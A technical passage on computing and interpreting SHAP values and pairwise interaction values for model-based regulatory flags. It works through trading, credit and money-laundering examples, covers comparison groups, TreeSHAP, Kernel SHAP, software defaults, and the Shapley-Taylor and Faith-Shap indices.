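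A comparison with peers explains why the model scored this trader higher than others in the same business. If the trader works at a desk that specializes in large trades, an investigator already expects large trades, and the third row of the table rightly directs attention to timing. But comparing with peers can hide a problem they all share. If every bank in a group has the same dangerously low capital ratio, that ratio gets an attribution near zero for all of them. A firm that prepares its own explanations could exploit this by choosing peers that share its most awkward feature. Regulators should therefore settle the definition of a peer before anyone sees the flag.

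Cases just below the threshold are the natural comparison for someone contesting a flag, because they show how the flagged case differed from those that were almost flagged. There is a close parallel in US credit law, where Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit or tell applicants of their right to request them. Sudjianto and Burakov note that the regulation and its official interpretations describe comparisons both with applicants at or slightly above the passing score and with all applicants.

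They also show that a narrower comparison group can change which feature contributes most to the gap in scores. One simulated applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. Delinquency contributed most when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, but revolving credit use contributed most when the comparison was with passing applicants who had more similar payment histories and used 27% of their credit on average. A lender could defend either comparison, but each would give the applicant a different idea of what went wrong.

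A group average can also hide very different comparisons. In the last row of the table, half the comparison trades are large trades on ordinary days, and the other half are small trades just before an announcement. Timing gets all 4 points of the difference when the comparison is with the first kind, and size gets all 4 when it is with the second. The average attributions of 2 and 2 describe neither comparison well. One of Lundberg and colleagues' algorithms averages in this way, so an analyst using it can look at the individual comparisons as well as the average.

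None of this makes the attributions wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that dependence on the reference is a failure only if the analyst doesn't state the reference or presents the result as the only possible answer. That seems right, but it is little help to a regulator who receives an explanation that omits the comparison group.

### What the model predicts when features are unknown

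The comparison group supplies values for unknown features, but there is more than one way to use it. The marginal value function is the simple rule behind the examples so far. It copies the unknown features from each comparison case in turn and averages the resulting scores:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} f\bigl(x_S,\, z^{(r)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

Here f is the model's score, x is the flagged case, z⁽ʳ⁾ is the r-th of R comparison cases, S is the set of known features and S̄ is the set of unknown ones. In software, this version is usually called "interventional".

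The conditional value function averages the score only over cases that share the known values:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

This is harder to calculate, because hardly any other case will match a flagged one on, say, seven exact numbers. In *shapr*, Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) describe software with two methods for handling this. One estimates how the unknown features are distributed given the known ones, then draws plausible values from that distribution. The other trains a regression model to predict the score from the known features alone. Both methods add a second model to the explanation, which a validator also has to check.

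The two functions agree in the two-feature model because its features are independent. B has a 10% chance of being present whether or not the trade is large, so both give v(A) = −2.6. When features are correlated, the functions can differ considerably.

The path-dependent value function works only for trees. It starts at the top of each tree and applies the following rule at every node j:

$$G(j) = \begin{cases} w_j & \text{if } j \text{ is an end point}\\[4pt] G(\text{the branch } x \text{ takes}) & \text{if } j \text{ tests a feature in } S\\[4pt] \dfrac{r_a\,G(a) + r_b\,G(b)}{r_j} & \text{if } j \text{ tests an unknown feature} \end{cases}$$

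Here w is a leaf value, a and b are the two branches below node j, and r is the number of training cases that passed through a node. The value v(S) is the sum of the results for all the trees. When a feature is unknown, the calculation follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases went each way.

The path-dependent method needs no separate comparison group, which is convenient but means the analyst cannot choose one. Developers often rebalance training data so that rare outcomes appear more often. If rebalancing left each feature present in half of the training cases, with the features still independent, the explanation of the flagged trade would start at −2.25 and give 1.625 to each feature, although only 10% of real trades have either one. Jullum and colleagues add that this method is meant to approximate the conditional version but is often severely biased in practice.

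The literature has not settled whether the marginal or the conditional version is better, and its terminology is confusing. According to Jullum and colleagues, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with a conditional expectation but proposed a method that estimates the marginal one. Gnasso (2026) argues in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* that the two measure different things. The marginal version describes how the model's output responds when someone sets its inputs, while the conditional version describes what information the known features carry about that output. A validator checking which inputs a model uses will usually want the marginal version, because it assigns zero to any feature the model ignores.

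Analysts must also decide what counts as one feature. Sudjianto and Burakov treat a borrower's revolving balance, credit limit and utilization as a single block, because utilization is the balance divided by the limit. Replacing only one of them would create a borrower who couldn't exist.

### How TreeSHAP reaches an exact answer

TreeSHAP, Lundberg and colleagues' fast method for tree models, sends all possible sets of known features down the tree together instead of running the path-dependent rule once for each set. When the tree tests a feature, the sets that include it follow only the branch that the flagged case takes, while the sets that omit it split between both branches in proportion to the number of training cases that went down each. At each end point, the algorithm can then calculate what share of the sets arrived and how much each feature changed that share.

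The two-feature model is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose its tree tests size first and timing second, and the training data has the same proportions as the original comparison group. Each end point's contribution to the attribution for size is its end value multiplied by two numbers. One is the share that gets past the size test when size is known, minus the share when it is unknown. The other is the share that gets past the timing test, averaged over the order in which timing is already known and the order in which it isn't.

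| End point | End value | Size: known minus unknown | Timing: average of both orders | Contribution to size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, just before | 1 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55 | 0.495 |
| Large, not just before | −3 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | (0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.45 | −1.215 |
| Not large, just before | −3 | 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 | (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55 | 1.485 |
| Not large, not just before | −4 | 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 | (0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.45 | 1.620 |

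The last column adds up to 2.385, the same value as before. The flagged trade never reaches three of the four end points, but they still matter because learning that the trade is large takes weight away from some of them.

A simple average no longer works when a path has more features, because the Shapley formula weights each set of features by its size. TreeSHAP therefore keeps a separate tally for each set size and extends the tallies at every new test. At an end point, it removes one feature at a time from the tallies to find that feature's weight. It also removes a feature partway down if the path tests it again, to avoid counting it twice.

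Features that aren't on the path to an end point get no attribution from it, so the calculation can skip them. This accounts for most of the saving. For T trees with at most L end points and depth D, the work grows as O(TLD²), whereas going through every subset of the M features takes O(TLM2^M). For 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features, the second is about 10³⁰ times larger. Lundberg and colleagues checked the fast version against the slow one on thousands of random models with fewer than 15 features.

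TreeSHAP is exact in that it applies the Shapley formula to its value function without sampling sets of features, but that value function may still be unsuitable for the question.

A second version of the algorithm handles the marginal value function. It takes the flagged case and one comparison case down the tree together, following a single branch as long as both cases would take it. When they would take different branches, it follows both and records which case supplied the feature's value. It then averages the results over the R comparison cases, and the whole computation takes O(TRL) time. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) gave the first complete proof that this works, partly so that practitioners would not be using one black box to explain another.

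Lundberg and colleagues also use this second version to explain outputs such as probabilities. They found no simple way to adjust Shapley values exactly for a nonlinear conversion like the one from log-odds to probability, so they combined this version with an approximation. A tree explainer's results may therefore be less exact for probabilities than for log-odds.

The number of trades in the comparison group also matters. If the analyst draws 100 trades at random from the original group, the attribution of 2.385 for size will typically be off by about 0.09. With 1,000 trades, the typical error is about 0.03. The calculation is exact for the trades drawn, but a different draw would give slightly different numbers. Computing time is becoming less of a reason to use small samples. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, explained 3 million cases with 127 features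 against 5 million comparison cases in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 44 minutes for the best earlier method.

### Kernel SHAP and sampling

A supervisor may be able to send inputs to a firm's model without seeing inside it, or the model may not consist of trees. Kernel SHAP needs only the model's outputs. It picks sets of known features, estimates v(S) for each, and looks for one number per feature such that the base value plus the numbers for the known features comes as close as possible to v(S). This is a weighted regression, in which a set of |S| known features out of M has the weight

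$$k(M,|S|) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

With ten features, a set with one known feature has 70 times the weight of a set with five. The empty and full sets have infinite weight, so the fit must equal the base value for the empty set and the score for the full set. In the two-feature model, that leaves 4.77 to divide between the features. Their separate values of v are equally far above the base value, so the best fit is again 2.385 each.

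If the regression includes every set, the results equal the Shapley values. With many features it has to use a random sample of sets, so two runs on the same flag can give different values. For a kidney disease model with 333 features, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that reducing this noise to a low level with methods of this kind would take almost two days of processor time for the SHAP values in their study, and more than three years for the interaction values. Jullum and colleagues report that pairing each set with its complement and correcting the weights gives the same accuracy with 5% to 50% as many sets.

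The regression's numbers add up to the score, but they may fit the partly known cases badly. A poor fit means that the features' contributions depend heavily on each other. For a trade known only to be large, the fit gives −3.77 + 2.385 = −1.385, while v(A) is −2.6. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* found that, on a text task, the additive fit explained a median of only a third of the weighted variation in log-odds.

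### Software defaults and what to record

The most widely used software for these calculations is the Python library shap. Its tree explainer has defaulted to "auto" since version 0.47 (March 2025). According to the SHAP documentation, this setting uses the marginal value function if the user supplies comparison data and the path-dependent one if not. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list no change to this default in version 0.52.0 (May 2026), and neither do the notes for a release candidate of 0.53.0. Gnasso's remark that recent releases default to the marginal version is therefore true only for users who supply comparison data. Another library, shapiq, defaults to the path-dependent version.

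So two analysts can run almost the same command on the same flag and get answers to different questions, because one of them left out the comparison data. The library's built-in check that the attributions add up to the score won't reveal this, since both sets of attributions pass it.

The default scale also varies with the model. The tree explainer uses log-odds for a classifier built with XGBoost, a boosted-tree package, but probabilities for a scikit-learn random forest. The explainer can convert boosted-tree scores to probabilities only with the marginal value function. The documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 random comparison cases. The "approximate" setting switches to the older Saabas method, which lacks consistency, so it is unsuitable for a flag that a party may contest.

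An agency or firm should store these choices with each flag, in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the numbers. For the flagged trade, the record might look like this:

| Setting | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and inputs | Two-feature model, version 1; large trade, just before an announcement |
| Output explained | Log-odds, averaged directly |
| Score and threshold | 1; flagged above 0 |
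| Comparison group | All trades screened in the previous quarter, with the rows saved |
| Base value | −3.77 |
| Value function | Marginal, set explicitly and not left on "auto" |
| Feature grouping | None |
| Algorithm | TreeSHAP, "approximate" off; for Kernel SHAP, also the number of sets and the random seed |
| Software | shap 0.52.0 |

Saving the comparison rows themselves is safer than saving a description of them, because software may use only a sample of the data it receives. Before version 0.52.0, shap did not log a message about this.

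## Calculating and reading pairwise interaction values

The flagged trade has the same SHAP values under the two-feature model and the additive model, but its SHAP interaction values differ. Interaction values assign part of the score to each pair of features and a main effect to each single feature. Lundberg and colleagues introduced them for tree models, adapting an index that the game theorists Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens published in 1999.

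### The second difference and the matrix

The calculation measures whether knowing one feature changes how much another adds. Suppose that the features in a group S are already known. For two further features, i and j, the second difference is

$$\nabla_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

This equals what i adds when j is known, minus what i adds when j is unknown. A value of zero means the two features act separately, at least when the features in S are the only others known. *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki et al., 2024) describes a positive value as synergy and a negative one as redundancy.

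With more than two features, the second difference can vary with S, so the formula takes a weighted average:

$$\Phi_{i,j} = \frac{1}{2(M-1)} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{\nabla_{ij}(S)}{\binom{M-2}{|S|}}$$

The binomial coefficient is the number of groups of size |S|, so each group size gets the same total weight, as in the Shapley formula. The 2 in the first fraction splits a pair's interaction value equally between two matrix entries, one in row i and one in row j. The pair's full interaction value is the sum of these halves. Lundberg and colleagues also call each half an interaction value, so a quoted figure may need doubling.

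The diagonal of the matrix holds the main effects. A feature's main effect is what remains of its SHAP value after subtracting its halves of all its interaction values:

$$\Phi_{i,i} = \phi_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \Phi_{i,j}$$

Each row therefore adds up to that feature's SHAP value, and the whole matrix plus the base value adds up to the score. If the row totals differ from the SHAP values reported for the same flag, the software probably used different settings for the two calculations, such as the path-dependent value function for one and the marginal value function for the other.

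TreeSHAP can fill in the matrix without going through every group of features. For each feature j, it calculates the SHAP values of the other features twice, once with j fixed as known and once as unknown. Φᵢⱼ is half the difference between feature i's two values. Repeating this for all M features takes O(TMLD²) time, or M times as long as calculating the SHAP values alone. For Lundberg, Erion and Lee's model with 100 features, the two runs per feature would raise the time per prediction from 0.08 seconds to 16 seconds. That would be practical for every flag, but perhaps not for every case an agency screens.

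### What the matrix shows for the flagged trade

In the two-feature model, S can only be the empty group, so there is just one second difference to calculate:

1 − (−2.6) − (−2.6) + (−3.77) = 2.43

Each half is 1.215, which leaves each feature with a main effect of 2.385 − 1.215 = 1.17.

| | Size | Timing | Row total (SHAP value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.17 | 1.215 | 2.385 |
| Timing | 1.215 | 1.17 | 2.385 |

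The flagged trade's score is 4.77 above the base value, and the combination of size and timing accounts for 2.43 of that, or about half. In the additive model the second difference is zero, so the combination contributes nothing and the main effects are 2.385 each. An investigator can tell from the matrix whether to treat size and timing as separate grounds for suspicion.

The matrix also shows how much the score depends on one feature once the other is known. If the flagged trade were a typical size, the expected score would fall by the main effect of size plus the whole interaction value, 1.17 + 2.43 = 3.6. The SHAP value for size, 2.385, understates this because it includes only half of the interaction value, and the other half goes to timing.

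Main effects are also easier than SHAP values to compare between cases. Here are all four kinds of trade, explained against the original comparison group:

| Trade | Main effect of size | Main effect of timing | Interaction value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, just before an announcement | 1.17 | 1.17 | 2.43 | 1 |
| Large, not just before | 1.17 | −0.13 | −0.27 | −3 |
| Not large, just before | −0.13 | 1.17 | −0.27 | −3 |
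| Not large, not just before | −0.13 | −0.13 | 0.03 | −4 |

The main effect of being large is 1.17 in both rows where it applies, but the SHAP value for size is 2.385 in one and 1.035 in the other. Lundberg and colleagues separated main effects from interactions in the same way for a model of mortality among American adults. A systolic blood pressure of 180 raised the model's log hazard, a measure of the risk of death, by 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the person. Most of that spread came from the interaction with age, because high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more in younger people.

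The model's only interaction term, 3AB, is positive, yet the table gives a large trade on an ordinary day an interaction value of −0.27. The value is negative because this trade lacks the combination of size and timing that some of the comparison trades have, not because the model treats the two as overlapping evidence. A negative interaction value shows redundancy only if the flagged case has both features.

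Real overlap does occur. In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) used a related index to examine a model of Boston house prices. For most of the influential pairs, the interaction moved the prediction in the opposite direction from the main effects. The researchers attributed this to correlation between the features.

### How the comparison group changes the interaction value

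The interaction value of 2.43 is smaller than the 3 in the model's formula because some of the comparison trades have one or both of the features. If the flagged trade is compared with a single trade that is neither large nor just before an announcement, the interaction value is 3. If the comparison trade shares either feature with the flagged trade, the interaction value is zero, because at most one feature differs between the two. The interaction value is therefore 3 times the share of comparison trades with neither feature, which is 81% in the original group.

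| Comparison group | Share with neither feature | Main effect of size | Main effect of timing | Interaction value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trade with neither feature | 100% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| All trades, each feature present in 10% | 81% | 1.17 | 1.17 | 2.43 |
| Each feature present in 50% | 25% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Peers who mostly make large trades | 9% | 0.13 | 3.33 | 0.27 |
| Trades just below the threshold | 0% | 2 | 2 | 0 |

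The last row is the most troubling because someone contesting a flag would naturally choose this comparison, yet it hides the interaction completely. Each trade in the group has only one of the two features, so the matrix is identical to that of an additive model with main effects of 2 and 2. A regulator can therefore conclude from a small interaction value that the model treats two features separately only if the comparison group has enough cases that differ from the flagged case in both.

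The number of trades in the comparison group also affects the interaction value. With 100 trades drawn at random from the original group, the value of 2.43 will typically be off by about 0.12, a slightly larger error than for the SHAP value of size.

### Interactions that come from the scale

Whether two features interact at all can depend on the scale. Take a model with the score −4 + 3A + 3B and compare a trade that has both features with one that has neither. In log-odds the scores are 2 with both features, −1 with either one alone and −4 with neither, so the second difference is 2 + 1 + 1 − 4 = 0. The corresponding probabilities are 88.1%, 26.9% and 1.8%, and their second difference is

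88.1 − 26.9 − 26.9 + 1.8 = 36.1 percentage points

On the probability scale, the model has a large positive interaction of about 0.36, which arises entirely from the uneven conversion of log-odds into probability. If the constant in the score were −1 instead of −4, the probabilities would be 99.3%, 88.1% and 26.9%, and the second difference would be −0.50. Size and timing would then appear redundant in the explanation, even though the model would still combine them in the same way.

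An agency that sets its priorities by probability may care that the two features together raise the probability by more than the sum of their separate effects. But a validator usually wants to know whether the model learned a special rule for the combination, and log-odds is the better scale for that. In the original two-feature model, the interaction accounts for 53 of the 70 percentage points by which the flagged trade's probability exceeds the base value, or about three-quarters of the rise, compared with half in log-odds.

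Explaining the flag itself instead of the score is even less informative about the model, because the interaction values mostly reflect where the threshold is set. With the threshold at 0 and the original comparison group, the interaction value is 81 points for both the two-feature model and the additive model, because each flags a trade only if it has both features. With the threshold at −3.5, both values are −81 points, because either feature is then enough for a flag and the other adds nothing.

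### Rules that need three features

A money-laundering classifier might add 6 to the score when an account has many recipients, rapid onward transfers and a common final destination, and nothing otherwise. Suppose an analyst compares an account with all three features to one with none. The features play the same role, so each has a SHAP value of 2.

For any pair, the second difference is 0 when the third feature is unknown and 6 when it is known. The interaction value is the average of the two, which is 3. The three pairs together therefore get 9 points, although there are only 6 to explain. Each main effect has to make up the difference:

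2 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −1

The matrix entries add up correctly, since 9 − 3 = 6, but an investigator could easily take the main effect of −1 to mean that having many recipients made the account less suspicious. No feature ever lowers the score in this model. The negative main effects correct for the pairwise values, which cannot by themselves represent a rule about three features.

The distortion grows with the size of the rule. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that when a score depends on all of n features being present together, the pairs receive n/2 times the total. For a rule that adds 12 when four features are all present, each of the six pairs gets 4 and each main effect is −3. They also consider a model that adds 1 for each of three features and a further c for all three together. (They give the main effects there as 1 − c/3, but their own definition leads to 1 − c/6, so these become negative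 only when c is above 6, not 3.)

The matrix can also fail to show a rule that the classifier has learned. Compliance staff often escalate a case when it meets at least two of three warning signs, and a classifier could learn the same rule. Suppose it adds 6 whenever at least two of the three features are present. The second difference for a pair is 6 when the third feature is unknown, because the pair is enough to add the 6 points. It is −6 when the third feature is known, because either member of the pair is then enough. The average is zero, so all the interaction values are zero and each main effect is 2. A model that adds 2 for each feature present would produce the same matrix. Dhamdhere and colleagues found this result for majority rules in general and considered it a serious flaw in the index.

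### The Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap

Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed a different index, Shapley-Taylor. In its pairwise version, a feature's main effect is what the feature adds on its own, v(i) − v(none), and everything that remains is divided among the pairs. If the features are revealed in a random order, a pair's share is the second difference calculated with the features that came before both of its members, averaged over all orders. This gives more weight to situations in which few other features are known. With three features, the second difference has a weight of ⅔ when the third feature is unknown and ⅓ when it is known, whereas SHAP interaction values weight the two equally.

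For the laundering rule, each pair therefore gets ⅓ × 6 = 2 and the main effects are zero, which is much easier to read than 3 and −1. Shapley-Taylor also detects the two-out-of-three rule, but it gives each pair ⅔ × 6 − ⅓ × 6 = 2, so the numbers are the same as for the laundering rule.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, extended the regression behind Kernel SHAP by adding a number for each pair, with the same weights. A group's predicted value is then the base value plus the main effects of its members and the interaction values of the pairs within it. With three features, Faith-Shap always gives the same answer as SHAP interaction values. For the laundering rule, this explains where the −1 comes from:

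| Features known | Actual value | SHAP values alone | Faith-Shap and SHAP interaction values | Shapley-Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Two | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| All three | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Sum of squared errors, all groups | | 60 | 6 | 12 |

No set of main effects and pairs can reproduce the three-way rule exactly. Faith-Shap comes as close as possible, with a total that is 1 too low when one feature is present and 1 too high when two are. The negative main effects are part of that best fit. Shapley-Taylor is exact when one feature is present but off by 2 when two are. With four or more features, the three indices can all differ. For the rule that adds 12 when four features are present, SHAP interaction values give 4 for each pair and −3 for each main effect, Faith-Shap gives 3.6 and −2.4, and Shapley-Taylor gives 2 and 0.

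The case for Faith-Shap rests partly on an example with 11 people working on a task. One person alone achieves nothing. With two or more, each person contributes 1, but every pair loses 0.1 through poor cooperation. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 in the description. SHAP interaction values give each pair zero. Shapley-Taylor gives each person zero, because nobody can do the task alone, and each pair +0.1, even though every pair cooperates poorly. Tsai and colleagues conclude that Shapley-Taylor gives too much weight to pairs and too little to single features. The criticism is fair, but in the equally simple case of the two-out-of-three rule, Faith-Shap misses an obvious interaction that Shapley-Taylor finds.

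Three rules that add 6 when all three features are present show what each index can and cannot distinguish:

| Rule | SHAP value of each feature | SHAP interaction and Faith-Shap: main effect, pair | Shapley-Taylor: main effect, pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature adds 2 | 2 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| 6 if at least two are present | 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| 6 only if all three are present | 2 | −1, 3 | 0, 2 |

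SHAP values can't distinguish between any of the three rules. Each index separates one rule from the other two, so identifying all three requires both columns.

### What each index preserves

Tsai and colleagues use four properties to uniquely define the Shapley value: linearity, symmetry, a value of zero for features that never change the model's output, and local accuracy. When pairs of features also receive values, many indices satisfy all four properties. Each index then needs a further condition to make it unique, and researchers disagree about which condition to use.

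| Index | Further condition | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP interaction values | A pair's value is the change in one feature's Shapley value when the other becomes known | Simple meaning for a pair; fast for trees | Main effects are a remainder and can have a misleading sign |
| Shapley-Taylor | Effects that need more features than the explanation allows go only to the largest groups it does allow | A main effect is what the feature adds alone | Pairs absorb all larger effects |
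| Faith-Shap | The numbers fit the value of every group as closely as possible | Best overall approximation | Harder to explain; slow to calculate exactly |

The pair values in Grabisch and Roubens' original index and the Shapley values do not add up to the score, and both rival papers criticize this. Lundberg and colleagues restore the total by subtracting half of each pair value from the Shapley value of each feature in the pair, which leaves the main effects. The objection therefore doesn't apply to their matrix as a whole, but its main effects can differ from the Shapley values.

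Under all three indices, adding half of each of a feature's pair values to its main effect gives its SHAP value, because the four basic properties allow only one value for each single feature. The indices differ only in how they divide that value between the main effect and the pairs.

*TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) calls Faith-Shap the principled choice when fidelity to the model matters. Muschalik and colleagues point out that SHAP interaction values also minimize an error in approximating the model, with slightly different weights, so the practical advantage of Faith-Shap may be modest. For a regulator, it is probably more useful to calculate both SHAP interaction values and Shapley-Taylor values and check whether they match.

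Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) explain why in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*. They proved that if a model contains no interactions among three or more features, all the pairwise indices agree and recover the model's own terms exactly. This holds for the marginal value function even when features are correlated, and for the conditional one when they are independent. So if the indices disagree under the marginal value function, the model must contain a larger interaction, and the main effects can't be taken at face value. Agreement for one flag is weaker evidence that there is none, because larger interactions can cancel out.

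Developers can also use the theorem to avoid the problem. If every tree in a boosted model makes at most two tests before reaching an end point, no term can involve more than two features. A matrix of main effects and pairs then completely describes the score relative to the comparison group. The restriction may reduce accuracy somewhat, but it could be worth accepting for a model whose flags people are likely to contest.

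### Going beyond pairs

Bordt and von Luxburg also defined n-Shapley values, which extend the explanation to groups of up to n features. These are SHAP values when n = 1 and SHAP interaction values when n = 2. When n equals the number of features, they divide the score completely, giving each group exactly what it adds beyond its smaller subgroups. For the laundering rule, the group of all three features then gets 6 and every other group gets 0.

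When n is lower, the effects of larger groups of features are distributed among smaller groups. SHAP values give each feature one-third of a three-way effect. SHAP interaction values add half of the effect to each pair and subtract one-sixth of it from each main effect, so the three-way effect of 6 becomes 3 for each pair and −1 for each main effect.

Even a complete division can be hard to read. For the two-out-of-three rule, each pair gets 6 and the group of three gets −12. The −12 is needed because the pairs alone would add up to 18, three times the real contribution. Stating the rule in words would be much clearer than listing these numbers.

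The number of terms is a bigger obstacle. A model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, applied the complete version to one prediction of bicycle rentals from ten features and got 751 nonzero values. Their alternative sorts the features into groups that interact and gives each group one number. For the same prediction, it grouped season with humidity and temperature, and day of the week with wind speed. The model had forecast high rentals for a Saturday that was warm and dry for winter, with little wind.

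Xu and colleagues decide which features may share a group by testing whether a pair's average second difference is zero. This test would miss the interactions in the two-out-of-three rule, because the second differences of 6 and −6 cancel. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss such interactions but report that it found most of the true ones in their experiments.

*Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) groups features for a similar reason. In its example, the score is X₁ + 2X₂X₃, all three features equal 1, and their averages are 0. Each feature has a SHAP value of 1, although changing X₂ or X₃ to 0 would lower the score by twice as much as changing X₁ to 0. The paper's method gives 1 to X₁ and 2 to X₂ and X₃ as a group. On the flagged trade, it would report a single 4.77 for size and timing together. An investigator would learn that the features interact but not that the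 combination accounts for only about half of the total. In a large boosted-tree model, where many features interact with at least one other, the groups could also become too big to be useful.

### Software and estimation

Muschalik and colleagues note that the shap library offers only one kind of interaction value, for pairs of features in tree models. They wrote shapiq partly to fill this gap, and it calculates SHAP interaction values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap for feature groups of any size. It uses Bordt and von Luxburg's definition, which it calls k-SII and which gives each pair one value. The flagged trade's pair would therefore appear as 2.43 in shapiq and as two entries of 1.215 in shap. An analyst moving between the libraries could easily report an interaction at half or twice its size.

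For tree models, shapiq originally used a method from *Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024), which extended the path-dependent calculation to groups of features of any size. The current shapiq code uses a faster algorithm from *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) for path-dependent explanations. shapiq can also calculate exact interaction values with the marginal value function, using comparison data that the user supplies. The marginal value function is usually the better option for explaining a flag, for the same reasons as with SHAP values.

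Many entries in the matrix may be exactly zero. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) shows that two features can have a nonzero interaction value only if at least one path through a tree tests both of them. A validator can use this to check a firm's claim that its model never combines two features. If the two never appear on the same path, the claim is true for every case, whatever the comparison group.

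Faith-Shap is harder to calculate. The tree method in the 2024 version of shapiq could calculate Faith-Shap values only for groups of the largest size requested, so a pairwise explanation would have lacked main effects. Kim and Lee's faster exact method took under 10 seconds for 20 features, but the time roughly doubles with each additional feature.

A supervisor who can query a model but not inspect it has to estimate interaction values from a sample of feature groups, and these estimates are noisier than estimates of SHAP values. Thies and colleagues analyzed one common sampling method. For single features, the upper limit on its variance grows with the logarithm of the number of features, but for pairs it grows in proportion to that number. Their own method fits a tree model to the sampled values, calculates that model's interactions exactly, and estimates a correction for what the trees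 missed. Across 54 datasets, it had lower error than the best earlier methods. They recommend the correction mainly for models with fewer than 30 features, because with more features it can add more noise than it removes.

Too few comparison cases can also create interactions that don't exist. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with a checkerboard pattern that depends on a fixed number of features together and has no effects involving fewer features. With small samples, their estimates showed such effects anyway. For a three-feature pattern, these false effects disappeared as the sample grew. For a seven-feature pattern, the estimates reliably showed the pattern but remained imprecise even with very large samples. Before acting on a surprising interaction value, an analyst should recalculate it with a much larger comparison group.

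## When features are correlated

Most of the examples so far have used independent features, for which the marginal and conditional value functions give the same answers. Features in financial data are rarely independent. Large accounts make large trades, and a bank that is short of capital is often short of cash too. When features are correlated, the choice of value function can determine whether an explanation credits a feature the model never uses, and whether it reports an interaction the model doesn't contain. Under either function, retraining a model can also reverse the ranking of two correlated features.

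### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Let x₁ be the size of a trade and x₂ the balance of the account behind it, each rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The two are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8. The flagged trade has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. The model's score is x₁, so it does not depend on the balance.

For normal features like these, learning that one of them is 1 raises the expected value of the other from 0 to 0.8. The conditional function takes this into account and the marginal function does not:

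| Features known | Marginal expected score | Conditional expected score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Size only | 1 | 1 |
| Balance only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under the conditional function, the balance adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if second, so its attribution is the average, 0.4. Size adds 1 if it comes first and 0.2 if second, so its attribution is 0.6. The marginal function attributes 1 to size and 0 to the balance.

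The 0.4 is calculated correctly, and someone who knew only the balance would be right to expect a higher score. But an investigator could misread the 0.4 as meaning that the model penalizes large accounts.

Gnasso ran a similar comparison for a whole model. In the simulation, x₁ and x₂ again had a correlation of 0.8, and the score was 2x₁ + x₃. A feature's importance was how much it reduced the squared error in predicting the score. The true importances of x₁ and the unused x₂ were 2.72 and 1.28 under the conditional function, and 4 and 0 under the marginal one. The conditional estimate for x₂ was statistically significant in all 60 runs of 500 cases each, so collecting more data would not remove the credit given to x₂.

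### A joint effect in a model that has none

Now let the score be x₁ + x₂. This model is additive, and the flagged trade scores 2. If only one feature is known, the marginal expected score is 1. The conditional one is 1.8, because the known feature also raises the expectation for the other. The second differences are

marginal: 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0

conditional: 2 − 1.8 − 1.8 + 0 = −1.6

Both functions give each feature a SHAP value of 1, so the disagreement appears only in the matrix. The marginal matrix has main effects of 1 and 1 and no interaction. The conditional one has main effects of 1.8 and 1.8 and an interaction value of −1.6. (The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* states that the two functions give different Shapley values whenever features are dependent. This trade is an exception, because its two features have the same value and the same role.)

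The interaction is negative because the two features share information. Knowing either feature alone suggests a score of 1.8, partly because it helps predict the other. Adding the two scores gives 3.6, which counts the overlap twice, and the −1.6 corrects for this. *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) calls this redundancy, as opposed to synergy, where two features contribute more together than separately. It also shows that when features are correlated, an additive model can still have conditional interactions.

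A negative value for one case doesn't reliably indicate redundancy, though. If both features are −1, the score is −2, the expected score given either feature alone is −1.8, and the interaction value is +1.6, even though the features overlap as much as before. Enouen and Liu therefore define redundancy over all cases, by whether the interaction tends to move in the opposite direction to the model's output. For a single flag, checking whether the interaction value offsets the main effects is more useful than checking whether it is negative.

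Redundancy in the data can also hide synergy in the model. For example, the original two-feature model is −4 + A + B + 3AB, where A is a large trade and B is a trade just before an announcement. Each feature is still present in 10% of the comparison group, but 5% of the trades now have both, up from 1%. The flagged trade still scores 1.

| Value function | SHAP value of size | SHAP value of timing | Interaction value |
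|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 2.325 | 2.325 | 2.55 |
| Conditional | 2.325 | 2.325 | −0.65 |
| Path-dependent, tree tests size first | 3.125 | 1.525 | 0.95 |
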